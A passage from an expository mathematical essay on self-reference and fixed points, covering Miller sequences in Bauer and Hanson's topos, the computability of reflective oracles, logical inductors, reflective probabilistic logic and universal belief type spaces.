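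The construction uses Kakutani's theorem on the space of all sequences a = a₀, a₁, a₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1.

1. Run program n on a name of a, and start with the interval from 0 to 1. Whenever the program outputs its kth approximation, keep only the part of the interval within 2^(−k) of it, unless nothing would be left. If the program correctly computes a number x, the interval shrinks to x. If the program never outputs anything, the interval remains [0,1].
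2. Different names of a may lead to different intervals. Let Jₙ(a) be their convex hull, which is the smallest interval that contains them all. If the program computes the same x from every name, Jₙ(a) contains only x.
3. Let F(a) be the set of all sequences whose nth term lies in Jₙ(a) for every n. This set is non-empty, closed and convex. F has a closed graph because the names form a compact space and each piece of output depends on only finitely many bits of a name.
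4. By Kakutani's theorem, some sequence μ belongs to F(μ), so μₙ lies in Jₙ(μ) for every n. If program n computes x from every name of μ, then μₙ = x.

This defeats diagonalisation. Suppose program n reads the first binary digit of μₙ and outputs 1 if the digit is 0, and 0 if the digit is 1. If μₙ were below 1/2, its first digit would be 0, so Jₙ(μ) would contain only 1 and μₙ would have to be 1, which is a contradiction. Similarly, if μₙ were above 1/2, it would have to be 0. So μₙ is exactly 1/2, which has two binary expansions. The program outputs 0 for one and 1 for the other, and the convex hull of these two outputs contains 1/2. The program's output depends on which expansion, or name, of μₙ it reads, just as the contrarian's behaviour depends on the oracle's random answer.

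Diagonalisation is much more powerful if its results may depend on names. *Results in descriptive set theory on some represented spaces* (2017) considers a space Y with a continuous procedure that turns every name of a value into a name of a different value, which may depend on the name the procedure reads. The paper proves that no continuous map from the infinite sequences of natural numbers reaches every continuous function from such sequences to Y. The interval [0,1] has such a procedure, an overlapping test that outputs 1 for small numbers and 0 for large ones. This argument does not apply to Miller's sequence, which only has to contain the numbers that a program computes regardless of the name it reads.

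### A universe in which the real numbers form a list

Bauer and Hanson build their topos from a Miller sequence μ. A statement is true in this topos if a single program provides evidence for it, whichever name of μ the program reads. For a real number x, the evidence is a program that approximates x to any accuracy whichever name it reads, though the approximations may differ from name to name.

We can then easily prove that every number between 0 and 1 is a term of μ. We need a program that turns evidence for x into a position m with μₘ = x. The evidence is a program that computes x from every name of μ. If this program has number m, then μₘ = x by Miller's theorem. So the program we need takes m as input and returns it unchanged.

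A similar argument, with the function ℓ(m, n) described earlier, shows that the whole numbers map onto [0,1]^ℕ, the set of all functions from the whole numbers to [0,1]. An ordinary program can compute ℓ without access to μ.

A universe built from programs has only countably many real numbers when counted from outside, since there are only countably many programs. They can still be uncountable from the inside. This happens in an older example, the effective topos, because it has no function that lists them all. In Bauer and Hanson's topos, the real numbers are countable from the inside too, because μ is a function there.

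Two principles of ordinary mathematics, the law of excluded middle and countable choice, fail in the topos. Countable choice is the principle that if there is at least one acceptable option for every whole number n, some function selects an acceptable option for each n. Cantor's interval proof has to choose between two overlapping conditions for every term of the sequence, and either principle would make the proof work. Excluded middle would let us take the first condition whenever it is true and the second otherwise, while countable choice would give us a function that fixes all the choices in advance. In the topos, a program can make each choice, but it may choose differently for different names of μ, so its choices do not form a function.

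Even in the topos, no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Flipping the nth entry of the nth sequence involves no overlapping conditions, so the ordinary diagonal argument still works. So although the agents have every policy with values in [0,1], they cannot have every yes-or-no policy.

In the topos, we can also determine that a real number x is at least 0 or that it is at most 0, which ordinary machines cannot always do. Every function from [0,1] to itself in the topos has a fixed point, including the one that sends y to y + x, with results below 0 replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. Its only fixed point is 1 if x is positive and 0 if x is negative, so an overlapping test on a fixed point establishes one of the two inequalities. If x is the advantage of one action over another, an agent can therefore always choose an action at least as good as the alternative,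 although its choice at a tie may depend on the name of μ.

Agents in the topos still cannot always determine whether two numbers are equal. If they could, they could also resolve the overlapping conditions in Cantor's proof, and the real numbers would be uncountable. No function in the topos has a jump, because a jump would let agents determine equality. Suppose f(0) = 0 and f(z) > 1 for every positive z. For any x and y, an overlapping test could then show either that f(|x − y|) is below 2/3, so x = y, or that it is above 1/3, so x ≠ y.

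In December 2026, it was still not known whether every function on the real numbers in the topos is continuous. Bauer and Hanson had tried to settle the question by adapting the proof of the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem, but did not succeed.

Compactness holds only for some covers of [0,1]. For any ε between 0 and 1, we can place an interval of length ε/2^(n+1) around each term μₙ, counting from n = 0. These intervals cover all of [0,1], although their lengths add up to only ε, and no finite number of them is enough. But if the endpoints of the covering intervals are rational, finitely many always suffice. To prove this, Bauer and Hanson adapt Orevkov's construction of a function on the square to build one that can have a fixed point only if finitely many of the intervals cover [0,1]. Brouwer's theorem, which holds in the topos, guarantees that this function has a fixed point.

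### What the oracle costs

Kakutani's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but gives no way to compute it. No program can compute the answer probabilities of a reflective oracle. If one could, we could build a deterministic machine that estimates, to within 1/4, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether this same machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The machine outputs 1 if its estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Because the machine is deterministic, the oracle must give the correct answer with probability 1. The estimate is then within 1/4 of that answer, so the machine outputs the opposite, which contradicts the answer being correct.

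*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that for each answer probability, a program can output a sequence of estimates that converges to it. The program need not indicate how accurate any estimate is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends the result to machines with any finite number of possible outputs.

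The program numbers all the questions and works in stages. At stage k, it looks for a table that answers the first k questions with probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). It rejects any table that conflicts with what the machines do within k steps. If a table passes, the program tries to extend it to one more question, changing the earlier probabilities by at most 2^(−k−1). If no extension passes, it backtracks.

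A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its probabilities gives a table that passes at every stage, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program revises each stage only finitely often, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle. However, an agent with a deadline cannot tell whether the program will still revise the answer the agent needs.

A limit-computable reflective oracle cannot decide which programs halt. If it could, a machine could use it to find when the guesses for a given probability would stop changing by more than a chosen amount. The machine could then estimate the oracle's probabilities to any accuracy, which would lead to the contradiction above.

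Other reflective oracles contain this information. If a machine never halts, the oracle may treat it as if it output 1 with any probability, including one whose digits encode which programs halt. With a suitable oracle, one of the agents therefore has Mennen's uncomputable constant policy. But each oracle has only countably many agents, so no single oracle provides all the constant policies.

The agents also have to share one oracle. The oracle determines which equilibrium they play, so agents with different oracles could prepare for different equilibria. The 2016 and 2025 papers use a shared oracle for the grain of truth problem, which is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are unsure which of these strategies their opponents use. By completing every machine, a program can list every strategy computable with the oracle. A player can then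 give each strategy a positive prior probability and still find a best response in the class.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* acknowledges that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify in general. The paper suggests that the assumption may suit members of a common culture, and describes it as sensible for a single agent that predicts its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles for such agents and also proposes a variant, the "reflective universal inductor".

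### Oracles for short-running machines

An oracle that has to be right only about machines with short running times can be computable. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a post from the agent foundations community, explains why restricting the requirement to machines that run in polynomial time is not enough. To find the output of a program that halts after an enormous number of steps, we can write a machine that takes a number n and simulates the program for n steps. If the program has not halted by then, the machine queries the oracle for its own output on 2^n. Writing down 2^n takes only about n steps, so the machine counts as fast. Starting from n = 10, the simulations last 10 steps, then 1,024, then a number of steps with 309 digits. A few more calls are enough for almost any program, so the oracle would have to be right about slow programs too.

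The post solves this by fixing a limit at the start on the running time of every machine in a chain of questions and on the length of the questions each machine asks. If a machine exceeds the limit, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many questions then remain, which makes the oracle computable.

Machines with such an oracle can still solve hard problems quickly. To find out whether a logical formula has a solution, a machine can describe another machine that guesses a solution at random and checks it. It then asks the oracle whether the guess succeeds with a probability above some threshold, which is set lower than the chance of guessing any one solution. A single question is enough, so problems in NP become easy. The post also argues that a machine can replace a long computation with a chain of questions. Each machine in the chain performs a few steps and asks the oracle what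 a machine continuing from there would output. The time limit then needs to be only about as large as the memory the computation uses, so polynomial time would be enough for every problem in PSPACE.

A contrarian with this oracle only has to write down one question about what its opponent does against a copy of itself and reverse the answer. Because it does not have to simulate the opponent, it can often stay within the same time limit as its opponents.

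These results are preliminary. One commenter found the argument about memory unclear and the proof that the oracles exist not rigorous, but expected that proof to work out. The construction from Nash equilibria supports this expectation because it covers finite sets of questions. However, computing the oracle's answers this way would be very slow. If questions can be up to 100 bits long and each machine can ask up to 100 of them, the game could have more than 10^32 players.

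## Which self-referential models of reasoning does continuity keep consistent?

Reflective oracles can answer questions about machines that consult them because a fixed-point theorem guarantees a consistent set of answers. The same kind of self-reference arises when a reasoner assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and when players in a game have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Continuity helps keep these models consistent too. In the cases below, it represents at most limited precision, not limited computing power.

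### Prices for statements about prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", before it can prove or refute them. The paper treats the reasoner as a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

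Traders try to profit from bad prices. On day n, a trader has time polynomial in n to write down a strategy, a formula for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, which must be continuous in those prices. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

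The formula must be continuous because a trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling could make unlimited profit in any market. For example, it could trade on the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", buying one share if the price is below 50 cents and selling one share otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, the statement is true, and the trader gains 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, the statement is false, and the trader keeps the 50 cents from the sale. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price, and it can repeat the trade with a new statement of the same kind whenever the theorem prover has settled the last one.

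If a ramp replaces the jump, the trader still buys one share at 49 cents or less and sells one at 51 cents or more, but in between its order changes linearly with the price. At 49.5 cents it buys half a share and gains about 25 cents, and at 49.99 cents it buys a hundredth of a share and gains half a cent. At exactly 50 cents it does not trade, so the market can set this price and lose nothing.

The general proof adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader wants to buy, then replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. With the jump, this sends every price below 1/2 to 1 and every other price to 0, as in the crude contrarian's response, so no price stays unchanged, but with the ramp, 1/2 does. If a strategy involves several statements, their prices form a point in a cube, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a point that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At such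 prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit whichever statements are true.

Prices close to this fixed point are enough. On day n, the market sets rational prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, so the total gain over all days stays below $1. Because the gain varies continuously with the prices, any rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet that day's limit, and a program can find some by trying one list of prices after another. Logical inductors can therefore be computable, although no program can compute the answer probabilities of a reflective oracle.

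Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the traders into one. They give each trader a range of possible budgets, scale down its trades so that it cannot overspend, and add up the results with smaller and smaller weights. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so they set prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

### What the traders' continuity represents

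Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reading the continuity condition as finite precision, so that a tiny change in price makes no real difference to a trader. But the trader with the jump does not need unusual precision or computing power, because prices in this market are rational numbers and a program can easily check whether a rational number is below 1/2. The time limit on traders is a separate condition and would not exclude the jump.

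Continuity also places no lasting limit on precision. Each strategy is a continuous function of finitely many prices between 0 and 1, so it is uniformly continuous. But writing 10^n takes only n + 1 digits, so a trader can use a ramp with slope 10^n on day n, and no single modulus of continuity holds for all days. The condition is there mainly for the proof. In the paper's words, "we required that trade strategies be continuous for precisely this purpose".

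Steeper ramps force the market to be more accurate. Suppose each day's statement is "the price of this statement today is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents. It does not settle on one side of 80 cents in any way that an efficient trader could predict, and the share of these statements that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

For statements that follow an efficiently computable pattern, logical inductors also learn whether their own current probabilities lie between two bounds, except when a probability is very close to one of them. The margin for these exceptions can shrink to 0 over time. However, no program can compute in general how many days it will take for a provable statement's probability to come close to 1.

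### A theory that is unsure of its exact probabilities

Alfred Tarski proved that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a liar sentence, which states that it is itself not true. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a partial way around this by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Instead of its own truth predicate, a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function.

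The construction explained in *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* starts from a theory, such as the standard axioms of set theory, and gives all the worlds in which its axioms hold weights that add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. The language also has a symbol P for probability, and a reflection principle connects P to the actual probabilities. If the probability of a sentence is strictly between two rational numbers, then the statement that P of that sentence is strictly between them has probability 1.

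Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 0.3". If G's probability were below 0.3, the theory would assign probability 1 to the claim that it is below 0.3. That claim is G, so G would have probability 1, a contradiction. If G's probability were above 0.3, the theory would assign probability 1 to the claim that it is above 0.3, so G would have probability 0, which is also a contradiction. G therefore has probability exactly 0.3. The theory assigns probability 1 to the claim that G's probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or between any closer bounds on either side of 0.3, but it assigns only probability 0.3 to the claim that G's probability is below 0.3.

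This is possible because some worlds contain infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In worlds whose weights total 0.3, the symbol P gives G a probability infinitesimally below 0.3, which makes G true. In the others, it gives G exactly 0.3 or infinitesimally more. If every world had only ordinary numbers, P would have to give G exactly 0.3 in all of them. G would then be false everywhere and have probability 0, which contradicts the value of 0.3.

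The principle works in one direction only. Let L be the sentence "the probability of L is below 1". By the same reasoning, L has probability 1. The theory therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that L's probability is below 1, which is wrong by an infinitesimal amount. If we also required that any claim about these probabilities be true whenever it has probability 1, L would produce a contradiction.

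A principle about exact values can lead to inconsistency even if it holds in only one direction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a system in which everything provable is certain, and adds the rule that if a sentence is certain, then it is certain that it is certain. The sentence "this sentence is not certain" makes this system inconsistent. If the sentence were certain, the rule would make its negation certain too, which is impossible, so the sentence is not certain. But that is what the sentence says, so we have proved it, and it must therefore be certain, which is a contradiction.

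### What the strict inequalities do

The existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem. For any assignment of probabilities Q, let F(Q) be the set of assignments that give probability 1 to the statement "the probability of φ is strictly between a and b" whenever Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, for every sentence φ. An assignment P that belongs to F(P) satisfies the reflection principle.

The proof needs strict inequalities because Kakutani's theorem requires F to have a closed graph. Suppose assignments Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … converge to Q. If Q gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, then so does Qₙ for all large enough n. If the corresponding assignments Pₙ in F(Qₙ) are certain that the sentence's probability lies in that range, and they converge to P, then P is certain of it too. The first step fails for the statement "the probability is at most 0.3". If Qₙ gives the sentence probability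 0.3 + 1/n, the statement is false for every Qₙ but true for Q.

Strict bounds are also the ones that a machine can confirm by reading better and better approximations. The condition therefore fits a reasoner that knows its own probabilities only approximately, but it does not limit how much the reasoner can compute. The theory is certain of every theorem from the start. If a program could compute its probabilities, an overlapping test could divide all sentences into those with probability above 1/3 and those with probability below 2/3. All the theorems would be in the first group and all the refutable sentences in the second, but no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences in this way. (A logical inductor avoids this problem because its probabilities only have to become coherent in the limit.)

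Making arithmetic the same in every world would not help. Every true sentence of arithmetic would then have probability 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that such probabilities cannot even be defined in arithmetic, because defining them would also define arithmetical truth.

The theory cannot assign probability 1 to its own reflection principle, either. Suppose it assigned probability 1 to the claim that P satisfies the principle and is coherent. In each world, if P gave G a probability below 0.3, the principle would raise it to 1, and if P gave G a probability above 0.3, the principle would lower it to 0. P would therefore give G exactly 0.3 in every world, so G would be false in every world and its probability would be 0 instead of 0.3. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the theory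 cannot even give positive probability to the claim that P satisfies the principle and is coherent.

### Beliefs about other players' beliefs

Suppose Ann and Bob are playing a game whose outcome depends on whether it rains. Ann has a probability for rain. She also has beliefs about Bob's probability, about Bob's beliefs about hers, and so on without end. In game theory, a player's type describes all of these beliefs. Let S be the set of outside possibilities, here "rain" and "no rain", and let T be the set of types. Each type should correspond to a probability distribution over S × T, the set of pairs of an outside possibility and a type of the other player. Ideally, every such distribution would belong to some type.

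This closely resembles Garrabrant's problem, in which every continuous policy towards agents in X should belong to some agent in X. But here a solution exists. *Beliefs about Beliefs Without Probabilities* (Epstein and Wang, 1996) credits Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir with constructing a space of types homeomorphic to the space of beliefs about nature and the opponents' types. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel later gave a three-step version for any Polish space S, which *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (Oyama, 2015) summarises.

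1. Describe Ann by a sequence of beliefs. The first is about S, the second is about S and Bob's first belief, the third is about S and Bob's first two beliefs, and so on.
2. Keep only the coherent sequences, in which each belief agrees with the earlier ones. If Ann's first belief gives rain a probability of 70%, her second must also give rain 70% in total. Kolmogorov's extension theorem then combines the whole sequence into one belief about S and Bob's full sequence.
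3. Keep only the players who are certain that the other player is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. These players are the types in T, and they have beliefs only about S and each other.

In this model, a sequence of beliefs converges if the average of every bounded continuous function under those beliefs converges. Oyama notes that the beliefs about a Polish space also form a Polish space. The construction can therefore make T Polish, although no Polish space has an agent for every continuous policy.

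### Why beliefs succeed where policies fail

Unlike policies, beliefs about a compact metric space always form a compact space. If Bob's type is a number between 0 and 1, being certain that it is 0.500 is almost the same belief as being certain that it is 0.501. For any given accuracy, we can therefore approximate every belief by one from a finite set, by rounding the types and their probabilities. No finite set of policies can approximate all policies this way, because policies can have arbitrarily narrow bumps.

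When S is compact, this gives a very short existence proof. Let each player's type be an infinite bit string. The beliefs about S and the other player's string form a compact metric space, and every such space is a continuous image of the set of infinite bit strings. If we use such a map to assign beliefs to types, every belief belongs to some type. Unlike the homeomorphism, the map may assign the same belief to several types. The same argument works for policies only if we fix a modulus of continuity in advance.

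Adding detail also causes fewer problems for beliefs than for policies. A belief about detailed descriptions of Bob determines a belief about rough descriptions, since Ann can ignore the details. A policy towards detailed descriptions doesn't determine one towards rough descriptions, because it may treat two opponents with the same rough description differently. Scott's D∞ solves this for functions by filling in the missing details with ⊥, but a policy that always gives an exact probability has no equivalent of ⊥.

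The diagonal argument also fails for beliefs. The closest counterpart to f(b, b) is the probability that a type gives to meeting a copy of itself, but a belief need not give each possible opponent a probability that depends on this number. A belief's probabilities must add up to 1, so it cannot choose them independently for each opponent the way a policy does.

A type can still be certain that its opponent belongs to a particular set. Let D be the set of types that give probability 0 to meeting their own copy, and suppose that type u is certain its opponent is in D. If u gave its own copy positive probability, u would have to be in D, and that probability would then be 0, a contradiction. Therefore u gives its own copy probability 0 and belongs to D. This is consistent because u can be certain that its opponent is in D without giving every member of D positive probability.

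Continuity in this model has little to do with computation. A type can include uncomputable probabilities at every level, and topology mainly ensures that every coherent sequence of beliefs describes a type. Heifetz and Samet (1998) prove in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* that a universal type space exists without topology, but coherent sequences of beliefs then do not always describe types.

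### Beliefs that single out a set exactly

The contradiction returns if a player must be able to consider exactly the members of a set possible. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, use a model without probabilities in which Ann, in each of her states, considers some of Bob's states possible, and vice versa. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of Bob that she considers possible. She assumes it if the states she considers possible are exactly those in which it is true. They show that Bob cannot assume that Ann thinks his assumption is mistaken while Ann believes that he assumes this.

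In the formal version, let D be the set of Ann's states in which she considers possible only those states of Bob in which he rules out her state. Suppose that in state x Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

- If x is in D, take any state y of Bob that x considers possible. Since y assumes D, it considers x possible. But x is in D, so y does not consider x possible.
- If x is not in D, then x considers possible some state y of Bob that considers x possible. Since y assumes D, it considers only members of D possible, so x is in D after all.

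Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann can never believe that Bob assumes D. If Bob can assume D, then "Bob assumes D" is a possible truth that Ann cannot assume. If Bob can't assume D, then either D is empty or Bob's beliefs have a gap at D. Brandenburger and Keisler show that if D is empty, some simpler assumption is missing, such as the assumption that Bob rules out nothing. So no model lets the players assume every possible truth about its states that can be expressed in first-order logic, the logic of statements built with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "for some".

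Several weaker requirements are consistent. For every non-empty set of the other player's states, each player can have a state in which they believe that the other's state is in the set, if they don't also have to assume it. For example, each player can consider exactly one of the other's states possible in each of their own states, with each of the other's states being the only possibility in at least one of them. It is also consistent for just one player to be able to assume every non-empty set of the other's states.

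Brandenburger and Keisler let the players' types be infinite bit strings and map them continuously onto the non-empty compact sets of the other player's states. The players can then assume any of these sets, including every possible truth that they can state without "not". Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she considers possible no state of Bob that considers her possible. The states outside D, in which she does consider such a state of Bob possible, form a compact set that can be defined without negation. D is open but not compact, so neither player has to be able to assume it.

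The compact sets suit players with limited precision, because a player who considers states arbitrarily close to s possible must also consider s possible. Probabilities lead to a similar restriction, because every belief has a smallest closed set to which it gives probability 1, and this set can never be D. But this condition does not represent limited computation either, because the players can assume uncountably many compact sets and programs can describe only countably many.

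Some explanations of rational players' behavior require models in which players can have all relevant beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler therefore ask whether some logic can express rationality and beliefs about rationality, have a complete model for every game, and still lead to the standard predictions of game theory.
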